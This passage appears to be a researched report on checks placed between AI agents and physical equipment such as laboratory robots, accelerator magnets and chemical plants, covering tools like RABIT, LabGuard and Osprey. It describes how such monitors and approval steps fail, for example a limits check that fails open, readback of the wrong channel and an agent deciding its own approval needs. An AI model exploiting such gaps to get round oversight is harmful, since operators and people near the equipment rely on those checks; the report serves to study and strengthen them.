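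The scale can't distinguish a pan from a cookbook, so the camera is still useful. They can fail even when used together, for instance if the vision software mistakes a heavy chopping board for a pan.

A separate sensor can also detect conditions that a camera may miss, such as a hob that is hot but not glowing. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor called Code-as-Monitor misses failures in which nothing visibly moves. For objects that do move, the monitor should also check how old its information is. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists the freshness of observations among the checks to make while a robot is running.

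Like the drain sensors in the vessel example, the scale should connect directly to the power control, so that a wrong entry in the map cannot override it.

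## Automated laboratories: checking each command against the state of the bench

A laboratory bench is harder to monitor than a hob because several machines share it, and one machine's action can make another's next action dangerous. A robot arm might carry a glass vial from a rack to a powder dispenser with a sliding door, then to a shaker and a hotplate. It is safe for the arm to enter the dispenser only if the door is open, and for the hotplate to heat the vial only if earlier steps put the right substances in the vial.

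In a self-driving laboratory, software runs this equipment and often chooses the next experiment, but people still work at the bench. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes liquid-handling robots that transfer liquids automatically while a technician loads plates, replaces pipette tips, moves samples and fixes faults. Any of these jobs can leave the software with an outdated record of the bench.

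Built-in limits let a hotplate cap its own temperature and an arm reject coordinates below the bench, but they do not protect one device from another. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, report that programmers try to prevent such damage with checks scattered through their experiment scripts. At the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, a dispenser's glass door had broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

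### RABIT: expected state against actual state

Wattoo and colleagues found no earlier work on the safety of self-driving laboratories. They built RABIT for the Hein Lab to intercept each command in an experiment script before it reaches a device. They took its rules from three months of recorded commands, from existing scripts and from the lab's researchers.

Eleven of the rules apply to most laboratories. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, a door may not close while an arm is inside, and a heater or shaker may run only with a filled container in place. Four more rules are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that liquid may be added to a container only after the solid.

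Suppose a script commands the arm to move a vial into the dispenser. RABIT checks that the dispenser door is open and, if a simulator is available, that the arm's path is clear. It records the state expected after the move, with the arm inside the dispenser, and forwards the command. After the move, it requests the status of every device. If the actual state differs from the expected one, RABIT treats the mismatch as a device malfunction, stops the experiment and alerts the researcher.

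This comparison works only if the status reports come from sensors. If the dispenser's driver only confirms that it received the command, the expected and reported states will match even when the door has jammed.

To test RABIT, a collaborator played an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially harmful changes to scripts. The researchers ran these scripts on cheap robot arms with toy and cardboard devices. RABIT caught 8 of the changes at first and 12 after improvements, including all 6 that could have broken expensive equipment. Adding the simulator raised the total to 13. RABIT raised no false alarms. Wattoo and colleagues warn that these rates may not hold in ordinary use.

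The faults that RABIT missed at first had quite different causes:

| Fault | Why RABIT missed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never picks up the vial | The gripper had no sensor to detect an object | RABIT still could not detect it |
| One arm moves into another | Converting between the arms' coordinates gave errors of about 3 cm | New rules let only one arm move at a time, or keep each in its own zone |
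| A vial in the gripper hits the platform | RABIT ignored the size of the held vial | The researchers added the vial's size |
| The arm skips an impossible move without an error | RABIT raised no alarm | The simulator caught it |

The missing vial is the most relevant case for AI agents. RABIT's rules include a variable for whether the gripper is holding something, but the testbed could not measure it, so the experiment continued without a vial. A pressure sensor in the gripper could have helped where more rules would not.

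When RABIT detects a fault, it stops the experiment immediately, as the Hein Lab recommended, but this could leave an arm holding a vial of volatile liquid where someone might bump into it. Wattoo and colleagues suggest a fail-safe response for such cases, which might mean returning the vial to its rack before stopping.

Setting up RABIT took a researcher about three hours, plus four hours of debugging with its developers. One mistake was a minus sign in a position, which would have made the tool check the wrong place. The nearby Berlinguette Lab had used sensors for safety but stopped because of malfunctions and the risk of frequent false alarms.

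Later tools check for more kinds of mistakes. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check each script before the run against 22 rules about the experiment itself. One rule forbids putting a pipette tip that has touched a DNA sample into a control well that should contain no DNA. Of 11 presumed correct scripts from the robot maker's tutorials and protocol library, two turned out to reuse tips wrongly.

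Google's VERID framework keeps a digital twin, a continually updated software model of the bench. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), the twin enforces limits on container volumes, clearances and chemical combinations before a run begins. *PUDA* (2026) lets an agent choose a named command and its settings but does not let it rewrite the code that drives the device.

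Some of this work is still only a design. *Safe-SDL* (2026) combines operating limits with control barrier functions and rules for completing or undoing a series of steps. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes Safe-SDL as the check before each command, but lists systematic hardware and safety validation as future work.

### From a safety manual to a blocked pour

Wattoo and colleagues wrote RABIT's rules by hand, but laboratories already have many more in safety manuals, procedures and chemical hazard statements. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate such rules into a form that software can enforce.

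Their main example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. Together they release toxic chlorine gas. LabGuard turns the rule into a record with six fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the type of check |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Links the rule to containers on the bench |
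| State predicate | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance | Sets the condition to test |
| Action scope | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the check runs |
| Severity | High | Sets the priority of the violation in the log |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens after a violation |

A compiler then converts the record into a monitor by selecting a ready-made check for chemical incompatibility from a library and filling in the two substances. If a field is missing, a substance is unknown or the library has no suitable check, the compiler rejects the record. The language model is used only for the translation, so it doesn't delay the robot during an experiment.

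Suppose beaker A contains hydrochloric acid and beaker B contains 40 millilitres of sodium hypochlorite solution. The robot is about to pour 10 millilitres from A into B. The rule covers pouring, so the monitor looks up the contents of B and finds the two substances on its list of incompatible pairs. It blocks the pour before the arm moves.

If the record shows water in B, LabGuard allows the pour and adds the acid to the record. A later attempt to add hypochlorite to B should fail the check. LabGuard can also modify an action. For example, if a requested joint speed exceeds 80% of the maximum, LabGuard reduces it to 80%.

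The chemical check is only a table lookup. It does not simulate reactions, so it will pass a dangerous pair that nobody has listed.

### What LabGuard's figures measure

Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in the PubChem chemical database, 50 written by experts for robots, and 20 from chemical safety references. They paraphrased these into 812 labelled examples, which five reviewers checked. Because the examples are paraphrases, they cover only 203 distinct rules.

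In the main test, the researchers trained the translator on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, holding out each source in turn. They then compiled the translator's records into monitors and ran a simulated robot with those monitors. In a second test, they withheld nine rules about hydrochloric acid from training.

| Method of translating the rules | Unsafe episodes, new source | False interventions, new source | Unsafe episodes, acid rules | False interventions, acid rules |
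|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text matching | 34.2% | 8.3% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Small base model, before training | 39.5% | 11.3% | 36.9% | 10.5% |
| Larger model, without training | 32.4% | 8.7% | 31.5% | 8.4% |
| LabGuard | 23.8% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 4.6% |

An unsafe episode is a simulated run in which the scoring software recorded an unsafe outcome. A false intervention blocks a safe action or changes it needlessly. Every row includes monitors, so the fall from 39.5% to 23.8% measures the benefit of translating rules better rather than of adding monitors. The baseline for that fall is weak, since simple text matching did better than the untrained base model.

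Even with LabGuard, nearly a quarter of episodes in the main test were unsafe. The share was lower for hydrochloric acid, about one in seven, but that figure is based on nine rules and varied by about eight percentage points between training runs.

Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios in a separate test that helps explain the remaining failures. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and raised seven false alarms. The monitors caught 54 and raised four false alarms when they used records that people had labelled correctly. The other 16 unsafe scenarios needed checks that the library did not contain, such as tracking the heat from a reaction.

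Translation errors therefore account for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses, and missing checks account for the other 16. A laboratory could prevent many of the translation errors by having an expert review each record before use, as the developers of the safety chip did with their formulas. It would need new kinds of monitor, and perhaps new sensors, to catch the rest.

The researchers also attached LabGuard to a learned robot controller in LabUtopia, a laboratory simulator. Across 14 tasks, from picking up an object to cleaning a beaker, LabGuard changed fewer than 0.5% of the controller's steps. Success rates did not fall on any task, and on one heating task the rate rose from 33.3% to 46.7%, although it varied by about ten points between runs.

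The low intervention rate suggests that LabGuard rarely disrupts the robot's work. It is weak evidence of safety, because a monitor that missed every hazard would have a rate of zero. LabGuard also logged the violations in these trials, so any hazard outside its rules was not counted.

For a harder test, Yang and colleagues used a weak controller and a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and scored every run afterwards. LabGuard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The filter on the arm's movements alone reduced them to 0.9, so much of the improvement probably came from controlling motion rather than the chemical rules.

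### Where the state of the bench comes from

LabGuard checks each action against a "live laboratory state", which includes the substance, volume and temperature in each container. The simulator supplies this information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a physical laboratory would add sensor noise and calibration errors, and that their results do not establish safety there.

On a real bench, software usually has to infer what a beaker contains from what someone loaded at the start and every transfer since, because no single instrument can show that beaker B contains 40 millilitres of sodium hypochlorite. A mistake stays in the record until a measurement corrects it.

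If LabGuard approves a transfer but the pipette has no tip, no liquid moves, yet the records for both containers change. If a technician replaces a beaker of water with one of sodium hypochlorite, the record still lists water, so the monitor allows the robot to add the acid. As with the household robots' shared maps, even a correct rule can't catch the error if the planner and the monitor use the same wrong record.

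Sensors can correct parts of the record, but each leaves something out:

| Sensor | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | How much weight a container gained or lost | Which substance was added; a swap for a container of equal weight |
| Door switch | Whether the door is closed | Whether a vial or a hand is inside |
| Barcode reader | Which labelled container is present | Whether someone filled it with the wrong substance |
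| Hotplate thermometer | The temperature of the plate | The temperature of the liquid, which may lag behind |
| Pipette pressure sensor | Whether liquid entered or left the tip normally | Whether it was the right liquid |
| Camera | Whether tips, lids and plates seem to be in place | Clear liquids and anything hidden from view |

Pressure sensing is standard on liquid-handling robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to Setty and colleagues. The cheaper Opentrons OT-2, common in university laboratories, has no comparable sensor. Setty and colleagues added a webcam and software that compares each pipetting movement with normal ones and sends doubtful cases to a vision-language model.

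The system detected a missing tip in all five trials. It detected an incomplete delivery in three of five trials with red dye and three of five with yellow, and in all ten dye trials when the model reviewed every case. With water, it detected none of five, or one of five when the model reviewed every case, because the liquid was barely visible on camera.

Stopping the robot took about 13 seconds, which may be fast enough to save the rest of a plate of samples but is far too slow to prevent a collision.

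A balance could check deliveries of water, which the camera detects poorly. A delivery of 100 microlitres weighs about 0.1 grams, so a balance accurate to 1 milligram could detect a shortfall of about 1%. It would have to weigh the plate after each delivery, since the final weight could not show which well was short. Vibration and evaporation would limit its accuracy.

Cameras are more useful for checking solid objects before a run. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) lists common setup errors, including a plate in the wrong slot, the wrong tips and a missing reservoir. But DeckCheck, an existing tool that compares images pixel by pixel, cannot detect a plate rotated 180 degrees. On a standard 96-well plate, the rotation moves every sample to a different position, such as from one corner to the opposite corner, so the robot misidentifies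 them all. A barcode on only one side of the plate could reveal the mistake.

Broader camera monitoring also misses hazards. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language system on data from a laboratory with three mobile robots. The system scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at deciding what to do. It would be useful as an additional alarm, but it is too unreliable to be the only permissive before a dangerous reaction.

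Designers can combine sensors to flag that the bench may have changed, even if they cannot identify what changed. For example, opening the bench's enclosure could trigger a switch that marks every container as "unconfirmed". The robot would then have to scan and weigh each container before using it. These checks would take time after every visit and would still not identify the liquid in a mislabelled bottle.

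When two chemicals are as dangerous together as hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, it is safer to keep one of them out of the robot's reach. Safety then doesn't depend on the records for either chemical being correct, as long as nobody brings the excluded one to the bench by mistake.

A person can also check the layout. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a chemistry robot for several days. Before the chemistry could begin, a technician at the robot had to log in and certify that the vials were in the right places. The technician can also make mistakes, but does not have to rely on the agent's record. Someone supervising from home has less independent evidence, because they may see only the same camera images and status messages as the agent.

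### Errors in working laboratories

Recent accounts of AI-run laboratories mostly describe spoiled data rather than injuries. They come largely from the systems' developers and cover a handful of campaigns, so they are weak evidence about how often accidents happen. They are more useful for understanding how errors about the state of the bench arise.

Möller and colleagues had their agent search for a mixture of ethanol and detergent that would form droplets with a contact angle of 65 degrees. The contact angle is the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface beneath it. A camera measured the angle, and an optimization program chose the next mixture. The agent's script recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, the worst possible result.

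The first failure occurred when the program suggested a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare. After it received a value of 180 degrees for that mixture, its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Later, the light behind the droplet shifted slightly, so the image software could not find the droplet's edge. As a result, two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best found so far, also received 180 degrees, and the program learned to avoid that promising range.

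The experimenter found the shifted light, but nobody told the agent during the campaign. When the agent reviewed the results, it recognized that a failed measurement should count as missing. It proposed retrying each failed mixture up to twice and leaving the result blank if there was still no reading. The operator approved the change, and the next five measurements all worked.

*AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review that also covers laboratories on Earth, likewise notes that if software scores failed transfers, blocked lines and unavailable instruments as poor results, an optimizer can learn a false relationship between the experiment and its outcome. A safety monitor also needs to distinguish a missing reading from a real one. An empty temperature field should mean "unknown" and block heating, because treating it as zero would make a hot container seem cold.

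The same agent later received a yield of exactly zero from another robot, marked as a valid analysis. The reaction could have made no product, or the software could have failed to detect it. When the operator asked it to investigate, the agent examined the raw spectrum and found no signal where the product should have appeared, which supported the zero. The agent could check the result this way only because it had access to the raw data as well as the final number.

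Some errors are in the reasoning rather than the measurements. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis experiment in which a language model made errors that only human inspection caught. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes Google's VERID tests, in which the system found what appeared to be a better molecule until control samples showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. A bench monitor would not detect such an error, because the robot may have performed every step correctly.

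In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) give a fuller record of what a command check can stop. Their agent sent jobs to a real instrument to analyse 28 chemical samples. The researcher wanted every sample measured, and the agent chose the order and which ones to repeat. Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Six were repeated calls or requests for samples already in the queue. Another was an attempt to start an analysis before the researcher had enabled the agent.

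Two samples still produced no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers. The software accepted those jobs because the requests were valid and the instrument was available. It did not check whether enough liquid had reached the instrument.

The researcher also raised the limit on analyses from 20 to 30 partway through. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went directly into the campaign's record. The agent stayed within the new limit, but the episode showed that a limit could be changed without going through the approval step. Liu and colleagues also note that none of their checks assesses whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. They suggest adding a separate hazard assessment before anyone approves a campaign's limits.

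## AI agents on plant and accelerator control systems

Engineers who connect a language model to a chemical plant or a particle accelerator usually put checks between the model and the existing controls. These checks can test different things. For example, when an agent tries to add 600 litres to a 1,000-litre vessel, one check confirms that the feed valve exists and accepts the command "open". Another uses a model of the plant to calculate that 600 litres will fit if the vessel holds 300 litres and its drain is shut. But the vessel might actually hold 700 litres, and only a measurement can rule that out.

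### One magnet setting at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, keeps electrons circulating in a ring, where they give off X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. If a wrong setting causes the ring to lose its electron beam, all the stations stop for at least 30 minutes and sometimes hours. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes requests from the control room and acts on this machine. The agent runs on Osprey, Berkeley Lab's agent framework.

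Osprey's *Architecture Overview* traces a small request through the framework, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in charge. An operator asks the agent to increase the current in a corrector, a small magnet that steers the beam, by 0.5 amps. The request then goes through six steps:

1. A second agent searches a database for the magnet's channel, the named value that sets its current.
2. Claude reads the channel, finds 1.2 amps, and works out a target of 1.7.
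3. A software switch confirms that the facility has allowed the agent to change settings at all.
4. A limits check compares 1.7 amps with the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step.
5. The operator sees the question "Write 1.7 A to SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT?" and approves.
6. Osprey sends the value to EPICS, the accelerator's control software, which passes it to the magnet's controller.

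For longer jobs, the agent writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) argue in *Osprey* that an agent that plans one step at a time can lose track of its goal and gives people few natural points to step in before something irreversible happens. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. The Advanced Light Source also requires operator approval for every write to the control system.

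The published operating result comes from a single experiment on the real accelerator. The ring's insertion devices are rows of magnets that produce X-rays, and a user asked the agent to test how the gap in each one affected beam size. The agent looked up the range of gaps from the previous three days and wrote a script to move each device through 30 positions and back. At each position, the script waited five seconds, then measured the beam five times in one second. The scan took about an hour and found no significant difference between the two directions. Hellert and colleagues estimate that the agent prepared the scan in a few minutes and that an expert would have needed several hours.

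Using recent gaps kept the scan within positions that the devices had already reached safely. But the archive can't show whether a technician has since started work on a device. The five-second wait is only an estimate of how long the magnets need to settle. A script could compare the measured gap with the requested one before each measurement.

### What "verified" means

In the corrector example, Claude receives the message "Write confirmed, verified at 1.7 A". How strong this confirmation is depends on how Osprey is configured. According to Osprey's *Add a Connector*, the default is to wait for a command acknowledgement, in which the device's controller reports that it has processed the write. For critical settings, the developers recommend readback, a slower check that reads the value again.

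In version 0.11.5, Osprey's code for EPICS reads back the same channel it has just written. EPICS often keeps the requested value and the measured value in separate channels, so this check may show only that the controller stored the request. If a magnet's power supply had failed, a request for 1.7 amps would still read back as 1.7 amps with no current in the coil. A facility can avoid this by comparing the requested value with the measured one.

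When the second reading disagrees with the first, Osprey's code still marks the write as a success and records the mismatch in a separate field, so a script that reads only the success field will continue. If the limits check itself fails with an unexpected error, the code logs a warning and sends the command anyway, so the check fails open. When the check works, Osprey does block values it finds out of range, and the accelerator's own protection remains in place.

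### Recovery steps through a state machine

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) instead keep a model within bounds by giving it a finite state machine, which lists the states a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. For the vessel, "overfull" might lead only to "feed stopped", which leads to "draining" and then to "ready".

When a fault occurs, the model proposes a path back to normal operation. A simulation agent checks that each step in the path is on the list of allowed steps. If the model tries to go straight from "overfull" to "draining", for example, the simulation agent reports the invalid step, and the model gets up to five more attempts.

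The researchers tested this on randomly generated state machines with 4 to 25 states. Averaged over the ten sizes in their results, the three models performed as follows:

| Model | Valid path at first attempt | Valid path within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% |

The retries help the two stronger models. But the "simulation" only checks whether a move is on the list and does not model the plant itself, so it would approve draining the vessel even if the drain had jammed shut. An ordinary search program would find the shortest path every time. The test therefore shows that these models can follow a list of rules when software corrects them, but it sent no commands to real equipment.

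A second experiment did use real equipment, two small laboratory heaters with a fan cooling one of them. In each cycle, GPT-3.5 received both temperatures and proposed a power for each heater for the next 30 seconds. One validation agent judged whether the average temperature would move towards the target, and another checked that the power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. The software then applied the best available setting.

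The model took an average of 34 seconds to decide, and once took 73. The heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures had changed by the time the model finished. Vyas and Mercangöz report that this mismatch confused the model and led to more retries, which lengthened the delay. When they paused a simulated plant while the model was reasoning, the average fell to 12 seconds. Pausing the plant removes the gap between checking its state and acting on it, so results from a paused simulation can make an agent look safer than it would be on a plant that keeps running.

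A conventional controller had smaller errors than the language models in both settings. Its average error on the real heaters was 0.76 degrees, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5. In simulation, the errors were 0.21 degrees for the conventional controller, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

The researchers also compared a model's temperature forecasts with a proper calculation. The forecast was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Current models would probably do the arithmetic much better than these older ones, but they still could not learn from arithmetic alone that someone had moved the fan.

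A follow-up paper, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), adds the missing plant model. Before any action, software tests each proposal in a simulation and checks it against the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If no proposal passes within a fixed time, a separate safety system takes over. The researchers tested the design with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor. The design takes its levels, flows and valve positions from the plant's sensors, so on a real plant a stuck level gauge would give the simulation the wrong starting point.

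### Checking a proposal against the plant's drawings

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a four-layer design that limits the language model to the layer that observes the plant. The model receives readings, drawings and operating procedures as text and can propose an action. Fixed programs with no language model in them determine whether the action goes ahead and, if so, carry it out.

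The verification program uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, an engineering drawing that shows how vessels, pipes, valves and sensors connect. If the model proposes opening valve XV-102 to drain the vessel, the program looks for that tag on the drawing, which would catch an invented valve. It confirms that the tag belongs to something that can move, unlike a level transmitter. It compares the proposal with the position the valve takes when it loses power, and then follows the pipes to find what the action would affect downstream. A separate list forbids particular actions in each scenario.

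Schall tested the design on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used since 1993. The verification program caught every faulty proposal in 43 test cases written for the purpose. In 50 further runs, a language model proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, and the program stopped every one that its rules covered.

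The second result is a good reason to keep the model from operating the valves. The first is harder to interpret. Even if all 43 cases were faulty and typical of a model's mistakes, a program that missed 1 mistake in 15 would have about a 5% chance of catching all 43. The perfect scores also apply only to the kinds of fault that the rules cover.

A drawing shows how engineers built the plant or intended to build it, but it can't show that a drain has jammed or that a vessel is already full. Someone still has to inspect the line in person, as the accident at the Indiana steel plant showed.

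### Which design measures the real plant

| Design | Is the command well formed? | Would it be safe in the modelled plant? | Is the plant in that state now? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Checks address, limits and step size | No plant model; a person judges | Reads the channel it will change | Working accelerator |
| State-machine planner | Checks each move against a list | Not tested | Assumed | Random state machines |
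| Heater controller | Checks power limits | The language model's own forecast | Reads temperatures, which soon go out of date | Real laboratory heaters |
| 2026 follow-up | Checks interlocks and operating limits | Simulation | Relies on the plant's sensors | Simulated mixer and reactor |
| Drawing-based checker | Checks tags and moving parts | Follows pipes, applies a list of forbidden actions | A drawing can't show this | Synthetic scenarios |

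None of these designs uses an independent check to answer the question in the fourth column. Osprey comes closest on a large machine, because it reads the present setting and requires approval from an operator who can look at other instruments. The only evidence of how well this works is one successful scan. The heater trials are more informative about failure, because the plant actually drifted away from the state the model was reasoning about.

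Existing interlocks can block an AI agent's commands. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that controls a machine for coating mirrors with thin layers. The agent's commands go through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. The agent can't alter or choose the X-ray measurements that determine whether the mirror came out right.

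*LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting agents to instruments, would require a similar check before hazardous operations such as switching on a laser or high voltage. The check is a permissive, meaning that the instrument would act only if its status included a positive report from the interlock. This protection would be stronger if the report came from a switch on the laser's enclosure than if it came from a variable set by another program.

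### What a human reviewer adds

An operator may know things that no channel records. A technician may have radioed that they are working on a magnet, or a visiting team may be halfway through a measurement that a scan would ruin. Someone beside a vessel can look through a sight glass, or hear liquid running through a drain that the software lists as shut. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, recommends training staff to check an AI system's output with other sensors or their own senses.

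Reviewers can use this knowledge only if they stop to think about it, and the approval question may not prompt them to. In the corrector example, Osprey's question gives the channel and the new value, but not the present value, the time of the reading or the reason for the change. An operator could easily approve 1.7 amps for the wrong magnet, since the neighbouring magnet's address may differ by one character.

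A reviewer who relies on the same screen as the agent can catch the agent's own mistakes but not errors in what the screen shows. If, in every 1,000 commands, the agent gets 20 wrong through its own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong valve, and 5 wrong because of misleading gauge readings, the reviewer could catch the 20 but not the 5.

| Safeguard | Agent's own mistakes that get through | Commands based on a false reading | Total |
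|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Reviewer catches 90% of the agent's mistakes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer catches 99% of them | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| First reviewer, plus a separate gauge that exposes 90% of false readings | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Review removes most of the errors in this example. Five of the seven errors that remain after the first reviewer come from the gauge, so a second gauge helps more than a much more careful reviewer. At Three Mile Island, several trained people looked at the same misleading light for over two hours.

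Approval also becomes a weaker check as it becomes more frequent. The hour-long scan at the Advanced Light Source involved a new setting every few seconds, too often for anyone to consider each one properly. The practical alternative is to approve the whole script, but the machine can change during the hour it runs, so the script has to check the machine's state before each move. Hellert and colleagues don't report how often operators rejected or corrected a plan, so it isn't possible to tell how many mistakes their approvals would catch.

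Other designers require approval less often. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on ions held in place by an electric field. The agent handles routine measurements alone, and the operator approves only the few safety-critical actions that can't be undone, such as switching off the field, which would lose all the ions. A fixed program identifies these actions by working out what the agent's code would do to the hardware.

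Osprey has a "selective" setting in which Claude decides whether an action needs approval. This is a poor choice for physical equipment because an agent that mistakes a vessel for nearly empty will probably classify filling it as routine, and so may not request approval when it is needed. The Advanced Light Source avoids this problem by requiring approval for every write.

An approval can also remain valid after the conditions that justified it have changed. Under *LAP*, each approval would apply to one exact command, work only once and expire, so an agent could not reuse it or change the values afterwards. A designer could go further and attach the readings that the reviewer saw. If the vessel held 300 litres at the time of approval and holds 420 when the command is about to run, the controller would refuse the command and request a new approval.

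### The advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries wrote in non-binding guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They reasoned that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that a model can produce plausible but false data.

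CISA and its partners expect language models to work mostly in a company's business systems, on data exported from the plant. They prefer that companies send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. They do not rule out AI that controls equipment directly, but they want companies to limit it unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

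On failsafes, the agencies mainly advise companies to make sure that any process run with AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds in advance for when this happens, such as a drop in the accuracy of the AI's output. They also advise companies to add possible AI failures to their existing safety and emergency procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

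The vessel's ordinary controller must therefore be able to stop the feed by itself if the agent stops communicating halfway through a batch. Handing over to a person takes more care, because an operator who relies on the agent's summary also accepts any mistakes in it. The handover should begin with fresh readings from the equipment.

The phrase "safety decisions" is vague. Deciding whether to shut down an overheating reactor is clearly a safety decision. Opening a feed valve is usually a production decision, but it is dangerous if the vessel is full. An agent can't know which kind of decision it is making unless it has correct information about the vessel.

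### What the builders say in reply

People who build these agents mostly accept that a language model should not be the safeguard. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Argonne National Laboratory draw on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, another large X-ray facility, in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". They argue that a written instruction to stay within limits is not a safety boundary, because the model may misread it. The equipment's firmware or control software should enforce the limits and reject any request outside them before it reaches the hardware.

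Du and colleagues prefer to restrict the agent's access at a gateway between its computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read the channels on a list and change only those its task requires. Neither the agent nor a script it writes can lift the restriction. They also want a shared lock on each instrument, so that an agent and a person can't send it conflicting commands. The lock has to be at a point that every program goes through, because a lock inside the agent's software would not stop anyone else.

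The main disagreement is about whether agents should have write access at all. Du and colleagues argue that agents can take over calibration, routine measurements and recovery from familiar faults, leaving scientists more time for research. Vyas and Mercangöz base their case on staffing and human error. They cite an estimate that more than 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030, and point out that operators get little practice with rare faults and may face a flood of alarms when one occurs.

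Three Mile Island gives this second argument some support, since an agent that connected the separate signs of a leak and suggested a stuck valve as the cause could have saved the reactor. But the agent would only have needed to read the instruments and advise someone to close the block valve. The case for letting an agent close the valve itself is weaker and rests mainly on saving time.

Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that language models may start as advisers before anyone trusts them with direct control, and they consider conventional controllers better for fast adjustments. Schall also calls the design advisory. On present evidence, write access is easiest to defend when it covers a few channels, a gateway enforces the limits, and the worst possible setting would waste time or samples rather than hurt someone.

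### European law and functional-safety standards

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, treats AI differently depending on whether it performs a safety function. An independent body, not just the manufacturer, must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour". The same applies when a safety function of this kind is built into a larger machine. The regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine with some autonomy stay within its defined task and space, and that people can correct it at any time.

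If a language model plans a robot arm's movements but a conventional laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes near, the listing does not apply, because machine learning plays no part in the safety function. The listing would apply if the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a camera and a neural network that keeps learning. It is less clear whether it applies to a network that stops learning before the sale, because the network's behaviour no longer evolves but it can still fail to recognize a person.

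Functional-safety standards have been slower to address AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, goes into more detail but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI outside one that can still affect it indirectly. CISA and its partners note that most international AI standards are written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the certification standards for safety equipment.

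Most of the agents described here belong in the indirect category, whose risk is easy to underestimate. In the earlier petrol-tank calculation, one demand every ten years and a PFD of 0.01 gave an overflow about once in 1,000 years. If an agent never touches the safety system but its mistakes add one demand a year, the system has to act eleven times as often, and the tank overflows about once in 91 years.

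## Designing one pre-action check in full

Suppose an AI agent is about to pump 200 litres of solvent into the 1,000-litre vessel from the earlier examples, which now has a heating jacket. The pump delivers 20 litres a minute, so the job takes ten minutes. The agent believes that the vessel has 600 litres in it, its drain is shut and its contents are cool. If any of this is wrong, the solvent could run out through the drain, overflow, or boil and fill the room with flammable vapour.

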